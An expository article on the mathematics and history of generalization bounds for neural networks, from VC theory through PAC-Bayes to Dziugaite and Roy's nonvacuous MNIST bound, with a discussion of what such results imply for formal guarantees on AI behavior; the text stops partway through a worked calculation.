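# What the history of nonvacuous generalization bounds teaches about formal guarantees on AI behavior

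## What is a generalization bound, and when does it say nothing?

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how often a trained model will err on new data from the same source as its training examples. The limit is the model's error on the training examples plus a penalty for the model's complexity, and it holds with a probability that the user picks in advance, often 95% or 99%. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the basic tools around 1970. For a long time, the limits computed for neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, were above 100% error, which rules nothing out because no model can err more often than that. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first useful limits for networks with many more weights (adjustable numbers) than training examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization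 Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) did the same for language models with over 800 million weights.

This history matters to people who want proofs that an AI system will behave safely. A theorem about a trained network can be correct and still rule nothing out, and theorists spent decades proving theorems of that kind before anyone found out how to get informative bounds. The mathematics that explains why the earlier bounds were uninformative and how later ones improved on them is short enough to give here nearly in full.

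### Risk, sample and confidence

A loss function scores each of a model $h$'s answers, from 0 for a right answer to 1 for a wrong one. The risk $R(h)$ is the average loss over the whole distribution of examples the model might be given. We can't compute the risk because we don't have the whole distribution, but we can compute the empirical risk $\hat R(h)$, the average loss over the $n$ examples at hand. A network that misclassifies 1,200 of its 60,000 training images has an empirical risk of 0.02.

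The choice of loss determines what the bound guarantees. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a fire alarm. A false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner for the fire brigade, and a missed fire costs a house worth 3 million, so an alarm with a low error rate may still be a bad one.

Two assumptions connect the empirical risk to the risk. The examples at hand must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution, and new examples must come from that same distribution. The second assumption fails in Seldin's example of a language model that learns from The Wall Street Journal and then has to read Twitter. Both are in English, but accuracy can still change dramatically. Neighboring words in a text are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues count a whole document as one example.

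The last part of a generalization bound is its confidence level. A sample can be unrepresentative by chance, since even a fair coin may land heads a thousand times in a row. Every bound therefore has a failure probability $\delta$ and holds with confidence $1-\delta$. If $\delta = 0.05$ and a researcher repeated the whole procedure on fresh samples, the resulting bound would be false at most one time in twenty, on average. The 5% limits the chance of drawing a sample that gives a false bound, not the share of inputs on which the model fails. The researcher can't tell from the data whether a particular sample gave a false bound.

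### From one fixed model to every model at once

Start with a single model that someone fixed before looking at the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, covers this case:

$$\Pr\big[R(h) \ge \hat R(h) + \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives it by looking at the exponential of $tn(R(h) - \hat R(h))$ for some positive $t$. A lemma of Hoeffding's caps the mean of that exponential at $e^{nt^2/8}$. Markov's inequality (a positive quantity exceeds $k$ times its mean with probability at most $1/k$) turns the cap into a probability of at most $e^{nt^2/8 - nt\varepsilon}$, and the choice $t = 4\varepsilon$ makes this as small as possible. Setting the result equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

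$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Training breaks the condition because it selects a model that did well on these same examples, so the model's empirical risk tends to understate its risk. Seldin gives an extreme example. A school has $2n$ students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner sees $n$ students and may choose any mapping from IDs to "even" or "odd", so it can choose one that fits all the observed students perfectly. For the other students, who make up at least half the school, the learner can only guess, so the mapping's risk is at least 25% while its empirical risk is zero.

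We can fix this by splitting the failure probability among all the models that training might have produced. Before seeing the data, we assign each model $h$ a share $P(h)$, with the shares adding up to at most 1. These shares are the prior. We then apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model with failure probability $\delta P(h)$ instead of $\delta$. This raises the ceiling for $h$ a little, and more for models with small shares.

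The union bound finishes the argument. It is the elementary fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Here the sum is $\delta$ times the total of all the shares, hence at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, no model in the whole collection breaks its own ceiling, and it no longer matters which one training picks:

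$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}} \quad \text{for all } h.$$

Seldin calls this the Occam's razor bound, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls it the countable hypothesis bound. "Description-length bound" is a more informative name, because $\ln 1/P(h)$ measures how much it takes to write the model down. Suppose a binary code for models is fixed before the data arrive, and no codeword is the beginning of another. A model whose codeword has $L$ bits gets the share $P(h) = 2^{-L}$. Kraft's inequality guarantees that these shares add up to at most 1. The penalty $\ln 1/P(h)$ is then $L \ln 2$, or about $0.69L$, so models with shorter descriptions get smaller penalties. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also gives the intuition that a description much shorter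 than the list of examples has no room to encode arbitrary labels. If a model that small fits the data, it has probably picked up a real pattern.

In the birthday case, both the model and the ceiling on its error are nearly worthless. There are $2^{2n}$ possible mappings, so equal shares give each one a codeword of $2n$ bits. The penalty is then at least $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, about 0.83, however many students the school has.

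The prior need not express a belief about which model is true, as Van Erven's *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) points out. Wilson adds that training need not use the prior. A badly chosen prior gives a loose bound that is still valid. But nobody may adjust the prior after seeing the data, because one could then train a network, give it a share of 1, and remove the penalty for complexity. Once the prior is fixed, the bound is easy to compute. As Wilson describes it, one trains a model by any method, measures its training error, looks up the size of its stored file, and puts both numbers into the formula, along with a small extra term, $2 \ln L$, for marking where the file ends.

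### From single models to clouds of models

A network's weights are real numbers, and an arbitrary real number has no finite description. We can round the weights, or stop requiring a single exact set of them. The union bound is also wasteful here because it counts models separately even when they behave almost identically, and it fails for a continuous range of models.

PAC-Bayes bounds (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct") extend the argument to distributions over models. Let $Q$ be the posterior, a distribution over models that one may choose after seeing the data, often a cloud of random noise around the trained weights. A stochastic network draws its weights afresh from $Q$ each time someone uses it. Write $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ for its average risk and average empirical risk. Then, in a slightly loosened form of the version that Seldin proves, with probability at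 least $1-\delta$,

$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}} \quad \text{for all } Q.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far the posterior $Q$ has moved from the prior $P$. It is the average of $\ln (Q(h)/P(h))$ over models $h$ drawn from $Q$. The natural logarithm gives a value in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ converts it to bits.

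A small example shows why the divergence counts as a description length. Suppose the prior spreads its weight evenly over $2^{20}$ models, about a million, so that naming any one of them takes 20 bits. Suppose also that $2^{12}$ of them, or 4,096, fit the data equally well, and that $Q$ picks among these at random. The divergence is then $\ln(2^{20}/2^{12})$, which is 8 bits. Those 8 bits identify the group the model belongs to, and not having to specify which member it is saves the other 12. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) explains the general case in the same way: the divergence is the number of bits needed to code a model drawn from $Q$, minus the bits saved because it doesn't matter which one was drawn. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model $h$ from a countable collection, no bits are saved, and the divergence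 is $\ln 1/P(h)$ again. If $Q$ does this when the prior is continuous, the divergence is infinite.

For a network whose 471,000 weights take up nearly two megabytes, Dziugaite and Roy found a posterior with a divergence of only 5,144 nats, or about 930 bytes.

As for the proof, Seldin's replaces the union bound with an inequality that holds for any function $f$ of the model, any $Q$ and any $P$:

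$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{P}[e^{f}].$$

If $f$ is $n$ times a suitable measure of the gap between risk and empirical risk, the last term contains all the randomness from the sample. That term involves the prior, which is fixed in advance, but not the posterior. A single use of Markov's inequality therefore bounds it with high probability for every posterior at once.

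### The budget for 60,000 images

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. If each of the network's 471,000 weights is stored in the usual 32 bits, the file has about 15.1 million bits, which makes $\ln 1/P(h)$ in the description-length bound about 10.4 million. Dividing by $2n = 120{,}000$ gives 87, and the square root is 9.3. The theorem therefore guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on new images is at most the training error plus 930 percentage points.

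Even if each weight were stored in a single bit, the penalty would be 1.65 and the bound would still be vacuous. More data would reduce the penalty, but at 32 bits per weight it would take about 5.2 million images to bring it below 1 and 522 million to bring it below 0.1.

The formula also shows how short a network's description must be to achieve a given penalty. With 60,000 images, the penalty drops below 1 once the description fits into about 21 KiB. A penalty of 0.1, meaning a ceiling ten percentage points above the training error, requires a description of at most about 216 bytes, roughly two sentences of plain text. Because the penalty depends on the square root of the description's length, making it ten times smaller requires a description a hundred times shorter.

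Confidence, by contrast, costs almost nothing. At $\delta = 0.05$ the term $\ln 1/\delta$ is 3 nats, a little over four bits. One chance of failure in a million costs 20 bits. Practically the whole price of the guarantee goes on specifying the model, which is why the rest of this history is mostly a story about finding cheaper specifications. (The classical bounds, which charge for everything a network could have learned, did no better.)

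There is a far cheaper route to a small number. A researcher can set $m$ images aside and let them influence neither the training nor the choice of model. From the standpoint of those images the finished network is one fixed model, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and the size of the network drops out:

$$R(h) \le \hat R_{\text{held-out}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 fresh images and 95% confidence, this held-out bound adds about 1.2 percentage points to the measured error. The images must have played no part in training or choosing the model. Seldin warns that calling something a test set does not make it one, because a team that tries several methods and keeps whichever scores best has used the test set for selection. If the team fixed its candidates in advance, the union bound can account for this, and choosing among 20 models raises the margin from 1.2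 points to 1.7. The team can't calculate this correction if it doesn't know how many candidates it tried.

A held-out bound is much tighter than a PAC-Bayes bound, but the test score it relies on only shows that a network generalizes. One reason to want a PAC-Bayes bound anyway is to explain why networks generalize, which was Dziugaite and Roy's goal.

### How bad is trivial?

A bound is vacuous if it permits performance no better than a trivial baseline, and nonvacuous otherwise. For error rates, Dziugaite and Roy use the most lenient baseline, 100%. Random guessing is a stricter baseline, and the choice between them can change whether a bound counts as vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues' table of nonvacuous results includes an earlier bound of 91.6% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in ten equally common classes. Random guessing has an error rate of 90% on these images, so the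 bound is vacuous by the stricter baseline.

Language models need a different baseline. They predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives equal probability to all $V$ tokens in its vocabulary has a loss of $\log_2 V$ bits per token, or about 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000. An upper bound of 12 bits per token would therefore be nonvacuous, though a model with a loss that high would be poor. If the loss is instead the fraction of top guesses that are wrong, the baseline is $1 - 1/V$, just under 100%.

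The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, since a model that gave the true token zero probability would incur an infinite loss, but Hoeffding's inequality needs a loss with a fixed range. If that range has width $\Delta$, the square-root term is multiplied by $\Delta$. Getting a bound for a language model therefore requires capping the loss first, and a higher cap makes the bound looser.

Calling a bound "nonvacuous" therefore means only that the theorem rules something out. The bound may still be too loose to satisfy anyone who has to rely on the model.

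### Guarantees over a distribution and over a set

Formal guarantees on an AI system's behavior take two main forms, both stated in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025). Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the system fails in situation $x$ and 0 otherwise. A statistical guarantee is a proof that the average of $f$ over a distribution of situations is below some threshold $\theta$. The paper cites a threshold of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for aircraft. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that $f(x) = 0$ for every $x$ in a stated set $X$. Generalization bounds are statistical guarantees in which the loss replaces $f$.

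Either way, the proof is about a mathematical object, and applying the result to the deployed system requires assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, call these assumptions the "bridge". If the proof is correct and the assumptions hold, the deployed system has the proven property. If an assumption fails, the theorem is still true, but the deployed system has no guarantee. They found 423 assumptions in 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, such as vehicles and robots. The assumptions about neural components were rarely explicit.

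A statistical guarantee depends on the assumptions above. The sample must be drawn independently, and the system must keep facing inputs from the same distribution. The prior must not depend on the data, or the held-out set must have played no part in the choices it is meant to check. The loss must measure the failures people care about. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, considers such guarantees the more feasible kind for complex systems. It also warns that they can miss rare events and cope badly with distribution shift. The first weakness follows from the definition of risk, since a system with a risk of 1% can fail every time on some kind of input if that kind makes up at most 1% of the distribution.

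A worst-case guarantee needs a specification (a precise statement of the property), a set $X$ that contains everything the system will encounter, and a faithful mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, but it does not need a distribution. The workshop report's example is ACAS Xu, a family of networks meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft, for which researchers can state the desired relation between inputs and outputs and check it formally. Properties that depend on meaning are harder because they typically have no formula, and nobody has one for "this image contains a pedestrian". The computation also grows quickly with network size. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but states that current methods cannot give strong assurance about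 how frontier systems behave.

The two forms differ most when someone is trying to make the system fail. An attacker searching for a harmful input is not drawing from the distribution behind the sample, so a statistical guarantee over that distribution does not protect against them. A worst-case guarantee still covers any input they find in $X$.

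## Why did the classical bounds fail for neural networks?

Classical bounds penalize a model for the size of the whole collection it came from. A neural network's architecture, its layout of layers and connections, defines a collection with one model for every setting of the weights. This collection is infinite, so we can't divide the failure probability equally among its members. But many settings of the weights give identical answers on any particular sample, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a way to count distinct sets of answers instead of models.

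### What the VC dimension counts

A collection of models shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points with 0s and 1s, some model in the collection gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension of the collection is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points that aren't in a row in every possible way, but can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

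*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) states the central theorem, which dates from 1971. With enough examples, the gap between risk and empirical risk becomes small for all models in the collection at once, whatever the distribution, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. For a VC dimension $v$ and $n$ examples, the gap is at most about $\sqrt{v/n}$, up to a constant factor, so the bound is vacuous unless $n$ is larger than $v$.

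A cleverer proof would not tighten the classical bounds much. Suppose a collection of models shatters 471,000 points, and the data are drawn from those points with equal probability. A sample of 55,000 leaves at least 416,000 points unseen, and the collection contains a model that is right on every sampled point and wrong on all the others, so its empirical risk is zero and its risk is at least 88%. Any risk bound that holds for every model in the collection and every distribution must therefore be at least 88% for that model.

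Networks have a large VC dimension because extra weights let them fit extra labels. A construction by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, makes this concrete. It fits any labels to $n$ distinct inputs of $k$ numbers each, using a two-layer network with only $2n+k$ weights:

- The first $k$ weights project the inputs onto a line, where they land at distinct positions.
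- Each of $n$ hidden units has a threshold just below one of these positions and outputs zero for anything to the left of it. The leftmost input therefore activates one unit, the next input two, and so on.
- We can then set the $n$ output weights in order. The first gives the leftmost input its label, the second corrects the next input without disturbing the first, and so on along the line.

Dziugaite and Roy trained on 55,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, so 110,784 weights are enough to fit the images with any labels. They note that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights. By that rule, a first layer of 72 hidden units already makes the bound vacuous, since its $72 \times 784 = 56{,}448$ weights outnumber the training images. For their network with 471,000 weights, the best known upper limit on the VC dimension was 26 million. With that limit as $v$ and the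 number of training images as $n$, $\sqrt{v/n}$ is about 22, or 2,200 percentage points.

The number of weights is only a rough guide to flexibility. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, an example Sterkenburg and colleagues mention, have one adjustable number but an infinite VC dimension.

### Networks that memorize random labels

Training may reach only a small, simple part of what the architecture can represent, in which case a bound for that part might still be useful. Zhang and colleagues tested whether training is limited in this way by training standard image classifiers on data with no pattern to learn.

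"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" reports experiments that replaced every training label with a random one in two image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million in 1,000 classes. The networks were trained with the same settings used for the correct labels. The table gives the results for two versions of the Inception network, without regularization (techniques meant to discourage memorizing, such as penalizing large weights).

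| Data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fit images of pure noise. As the researchers randomized a larger share of the CIFAR-10 labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily to 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

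The random-label experiment rules out a tight bound that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm, the images and the number of examples. These stayed the same when the labels changed, so such a bound has the same value for random labels as for true ones. The random-label data are still i.i.d., so the bound must hold for them, and their true gap is 90 percentage points. The bound must therefore be at least 90 points for the network trained on true labels too, although its real gap is 14 points.

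The best-known refinements of the VC dimension have the same problem. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best model in a collection can match random labels. This is nearly what the experiment measured, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to its maximum of 1. Uniform stability is the most that replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss, and it doesn't depend on the actual labels either.

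Regularization doesn't explain the results. Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.05% with regularization, only about three points higher than without it. With a penalty on large weights, Inception could still fit random labels, though AlexNet could not.

### Bounds from norms and margins

An informative bound has to depend on something that differs between the two experiments, such as the trained weights. Norm and margin bounds do. A network gives each class a score, and the margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) and Neyshabur and colleagues (2018) proved well-known bounds of this type. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, write both in one form, which is roughly

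$$R(h) \le \hat R_\gamma(h) + C\,\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\Big(\prod_i \|W_i\|\Big)\cdot \mathrm{dist}.$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$, and $B$ is the maximum length of an input. The norm $\|W_i\|$ is the most layer $i$ can stretch its input, so the product of these norms limits how much the whole network can magnify a small change. The term $\mathrm{dist}$ measures how far training moved the weights from their random starting point, and $C$ depends on the network's depth and width. A network with wide margins and little magnification would give the same answers if its weights were slightly different, so we don't need to specify them as precisely.

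The product of norms grows exponentially with depth, which in practice makes these bounds enormous. Dziugaite and Roy tested a related bound on a two-layer network with 600 hidden units. With the usual starting weights, the bound was vacuous before training began, so they used starting weights 400 times smaller. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, when the network was hardly better than chance. A very strong penalty on the relevant norm brought the bound below 100%, but the training error then stayed at 20% to 30%. Even then, the bound was no better than the 50% error of guessing between two classes.

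Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds can also get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes, updating the weights after every example, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Doubling the data therefore cut the test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by 60% or more. Larger samples led to larger weights, which increased the bounds by more than the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator reduced them. The bounds scaled better with sample size when each update used more examples. The crude VC bound, by contrast, shrinks as the sample grows.

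### A case where uniform convergence must fail

All these bounds rely on uniform convergence, meaning they limit the gap between risk and empirical risk for every model in some collection at once. Shrinking the collection can tighten the bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem where the bound is still vacuous when the collection is as small as possible, containing only the models that a training algorithm outputs on typical samples.

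Each input has two parts. The first is a signal, $2yu$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$), $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, and $n$ is the number of training inputs. The second is Gaussian noise in $D$ dimensions, with variance $32/D$ in each dimension and $D$ much larger than $n$. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one training step. Its weights on the signal become $2nu$, and its weights on the noise become the sum of the training inputs' noise vectors, each multiplied by that input's label.

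On a new input, the signal contributes $2nu \cdot 2yu = 4y$ to the output. The noise contributes almost nothing, because independent random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise also matches a copy of itself in the weights, which adds about $32y$. If we reverse that input's noise but keep its signal and label, the output becomes about $4y - 32y = -28y$, and the classifier gets it wrong. The same happens for all the training inputs.

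Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. Uniform convergence lets us exclude a fraction $\delta$ of possible samples, but they must be the same ones for every model. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, at least one sample and its reversal both remain. The classifier trained on that sample has a risk below some tiny $\varepsilon$ but an empirical risk of 1 on the reversal, so no uniform bound on the gap can be smaller than $1-\varepsilon$.

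Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same behavior in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got every moved point wrong, although its test error was low. They conjecture that trained networks in general have a simple decision boundary with microscopic irregularities around the training data.

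The theorem concerns two-sided bounds. In the example, the classifier does worse on the strange sample than it does in general, which is harmless. A guarantee of good behavior only needs to limit how much worse the classifier does in general than on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their result would not cover a purely one-sided bound, but they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples. Their result does not settle whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization.

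Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, concede that uniform convergence fails for the trained model in such cases and apply it to a stand-in, $Q$. The gap for the trained model $h$ splits into three parts:

$$R(h)-\hat R(h) = [R(h)-R(Q)] + [R(Q)-\hat R(Q)] + [\hat R(Q)-\hat R(h)].$$

If $Q$ belongs to a simpler collection, uniform convergence can limit the middle part, and other arguments have to limit the other two.

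Their example is a classifier of bit strings that is wrong only on copies of its training inputs with every bit flipped. Its risk is tiny, but the flipped set is as likely to be drawn as the original training set, so uniform convergence fails as before. To build the stand-in, they discard the first few bits of every training input and redraw them at random for each new input. This leaves the average risk unchanged and hardly affects the training error, but the stand-in rarely errs on the flipped copies. With 55,000 strings of 1,000 bits each, their formula limits the expected gap to about 0.3% when they discard 30 bits per string.

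The reply shows that uniform convergence can still be part of an explanation of generalization. It doesn't provide a numerical bound for a real network, because Negrea and colleagues chose their stand-ins using full knowledge of how the artificial problems worked.

### Looking for a measure that always works

A quantity might track generalization even if the bound containing it is too large. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 complexity measures with how well networks generalized, using over 10,000 image classifiers trained with systematically varied settings. Some measures looked promising, while others failed surprisingly. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) points out that the study reported average performance and didn't systematically vary the data.

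Average results hid the measures' failures in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), a follow-up by Dziugaite and colleagues, examined 24 measures using 1.6 million comparisons between networks. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but each of the 24 had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

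Gastpar and colleagues then asked whether any measure could always work. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), they studied "uniformly tight" bounds, which stay close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution. They proved that no bound computed from only the training set and the trained model can be uniformly tight when the collection of models is rich enough to fit any labels. If the bound may also depend on the learning algorithm, there is still a trade-off, because an algorithm that learns certain distributions well can't have a bound that is tight on all of them.

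In the birthday example, suppose a model fits its training set perfectly. In one world the model is right about everything else, and in another all the remaining labels are coin flips. The training set and the model can be identical in both worlds, so the bound is the same in both. It must allow an error rate of about 50% to be valid in the second world, which makes it far too high in the first.

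This result rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It still allows a bound that is valid for every distribution but tight only for some, perhaps including the ones we care about. It also allows bounds computed from held-out data, since fresh examples would differ between the two cases.

### Did the older theory already explain this?

Wilson argues that description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds, whose basic ideas are decades old, already account for these findings. Understanding deep learning, he writes, "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." In his view, generalization depends on whether training favors simple models among those that fit, however many others the architecture could represent. He demonstrates this with a degree-150 polynomial, penalizing coefficients much more heavily on higher powers of $x$. The polynomial can fit pure noise exactly, but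 on structured data it mostly uses the low powers and predicts reasonably well.

Description-length bounds are also typically vacuous for models that fit random labels, as they should be. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a model that reproduces them typically needs a description at least that long. At that length, the penalty is about 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous. A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description.

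Sterkenburg and colleagues object that description-length bounds don't explain why networks generalize. Whether a description is short depends on the code, and the bound is small only if models that are short in the chosen code also fit the data. The theorem doesn't prove that they will, so this remains an assumption about the world. Wilson answers that both large networks and real-world data are biased toward simplicity, and he supports this with experiments, but he agrees that researchers are only beginning to understand why the bias is stronger in larger networks.

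The objection matters less to someone who wants a guarantee, because a badly chosen code only loosens the bound. The harder problem is that a trained network's exact weights contain the microscopic irregularities that Nagarajan and Kolter described, which take far too many bits to specify. They suggest that the researchers who obtained strong bounds may have removed the irregularities by modifying the network, for instance by compressing it or, as Dziugaite and Roy did in 2017, adding noise to its weights.

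## How did tuning the posterior produce the first useful numbers?

Adding noise to a network's weights shortens the network's description, but too much noise ruins its accuracy. Researchers got the first nonvacuous bounds by looking for the right amount of noise for each weight.

### Testing one weight at a time

Langford and Caruana tuned the posterior in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), for networks with only two hidden units. They trained a network in the usual way. Then, for each weight, they kept the others fixed and found the amount of Gaussian noise that lowered training accuracy by a chosen amount, either 1 or 5 percentage points. Adding noise to all the weights at once lowered accuracy by more than that, so they scaled the noise down by a common factor until the total drop matched the chosen amount. This gave them the posterior. Their prior was a Gaussian centered on zero,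 with the same variance for every weight. A weight that hardly affects the network's answers gets a lot of noise, and so adds little to the KL divergence.

Langford and Caruana tried the method on 100 synthetic examples, where only one of the 25 inputs carried information about the label, and on 200 examples from Adult, a standard dataset of census records. The bounds were nonvacuous and 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the best bounds for ordinary networks, which could exceed 10,000% error. The noise also reduced accuracy less on new data than on the training data. On Adult, test accuracy fell by about half a point and training accuracy by one point. They describe the approach as a new division of labor, in which the experimenter works harder so that the theoretician's bound is much tighter.

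The method doesn't carry over to large networks. Dziugaite and Roy point out that when a network has far more weights than it needs, changing a single weight often barely affects the training error. Each weight then seems to tolerate enormous noise, but the network would fail if all the weights received that much noise at once. Scaling all the noise down by a common factor doesn't solve this, because testing weights one at a time gives little information about which ones matter more.

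### Optimizing the whole cloud

Dziugaite and Roy replaced the separate tests with gradient descent on the bound. They could do this because a PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once.

They started with ordinary training on a two-class version of MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. After 20 passes through 55,000 images, the networks made almost no errors on them. The next step was to put a Gaussian around the trained weights, with a separate variance $s_i$ for each weight $w_i$. The prior was also a Gaussian, with center $w_0$ and a single variance $\lambda$. For two such Gaussians the KL divergence is a sum over the weights:

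$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac12\sum_i\left[\frac{(w_i-w_{0,i})^2}{\lambda} + \frac{s_i}{\lambda} - 1 - \ln\frac{s_i}{\lambda}\right].$$

The first term measures how far a weight has moved from the prior's center. A move of one prior standard deviation adds half a nat to the KL divergence. The other terms measure how much more precisely the posterior specifies the weight than the prior does, and they sum to zero when $s_i = \lambda$. If the noise around a weight has a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, these terms add 1.8 nats, and each further halving of the noise adds about one bit. A weight that stays at the prior's center with the prior's variance adds nothing, so a network can have any number of such weights without loosening the bound.

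Dziugaite and Roy got much better bounds by centering the prior on the random weights from which training started than by centering it on zero. The reason is symmetry. The 600 hidden units in a layer can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A prior centered on zero treats all $600!$ orders alike, but the posterior is centered on one of them, so up to $\ln 600!$, or about 3,200 nats, of the divergence may come from specifying an order that makes no difference. Averaging the posterior over all the orders would remove this excess, but nobody knows how to compute the resulting divergence. The random starting weights already put the units in some order, and Dziugaite and Roy expected training to preserve much of it. These weights are a valid center for the prior because they are drawn without using the data.

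The prior's variance $\lambda$ was harder to choose in advance, so they chose it from a fixed list, $\lambda = 0.1\,e^{-j/100}$ for $j = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and used a union bound to account for the choice. The $j$-th value gets a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$, and these probabilities add up to $\delta$. Choosing the $j$-th value then adds $2\ln j + \ln(\pi^2/6)$ nats to the divergence. At $\lambda = e^{-6}$, where their search began, this is about 12 nats, compared with a total of several thousand.

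The search itself minimized

$$\text{average training loss of the noisy network} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \text{small terms}}{2(n-1)}}.$$

A count of errors has no useful gradient, so the first part of the formula used the logistic loss, a smooth function that is never smaller than the error. At each of 200,000 steps the program drew fresh noise, computed the gradient, and adjusted the weights, their variances and $\lambda$ together. The first part reduced the noise in weights where it raised the loss. In other weights, the second part increased the noise and moved the weight back toward its starting value.

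The search could move the center of the cloud away from the trained network, but it didn't move the center far. In every experiment with true labels, the original trained weights were closer to the center, measured relative to the noise, than a typical draw from the cloud.

The last step was to estimate the stochastic network's training error. This error is an average over infinitely many settings of the weights, so Dziugaite and Roy estimated it from 150,000 random draws and added a margin of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points for sampling error. They allowed a 1% chance that this estimate would fail and a 2.5% chance that the PAC-Bayes bound would, so the final result holds with 96.5% confidence.

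### From 5,144 nats to a bound of 16%

The square-root formula is convenient for gradient descent, but Dziugaite and Roy computed their final numbers from a sharper inequality. It uses the binary KL divergence, which compares two error rates $q$ and $p$ as if they were the biases of two coins:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = q\ln\frac qp + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all posteriors at once,

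$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le c, \qquad c = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}.$$

The bound on the risk is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(Q)\|p)$ is at most $c$. This $p$ has no simple formula, but a few steps of Newton's method find it.

For the network with one layer of 600 hidden units, the divergence is 5,144 nats. Dividing by 54,999 gives 0.0935, and the small terms, including the charge for choosing $\lambda$, bring $c$ to about 0.094. The stochastic network's training error is 0.028. Trying $p = 0.161$ gives

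$$0.028\ln\frac{0.028}{0.161} + 0.972\ln\frac{0.972}{0.839} \approx -0.049 + 0.143 = 0.094,$$

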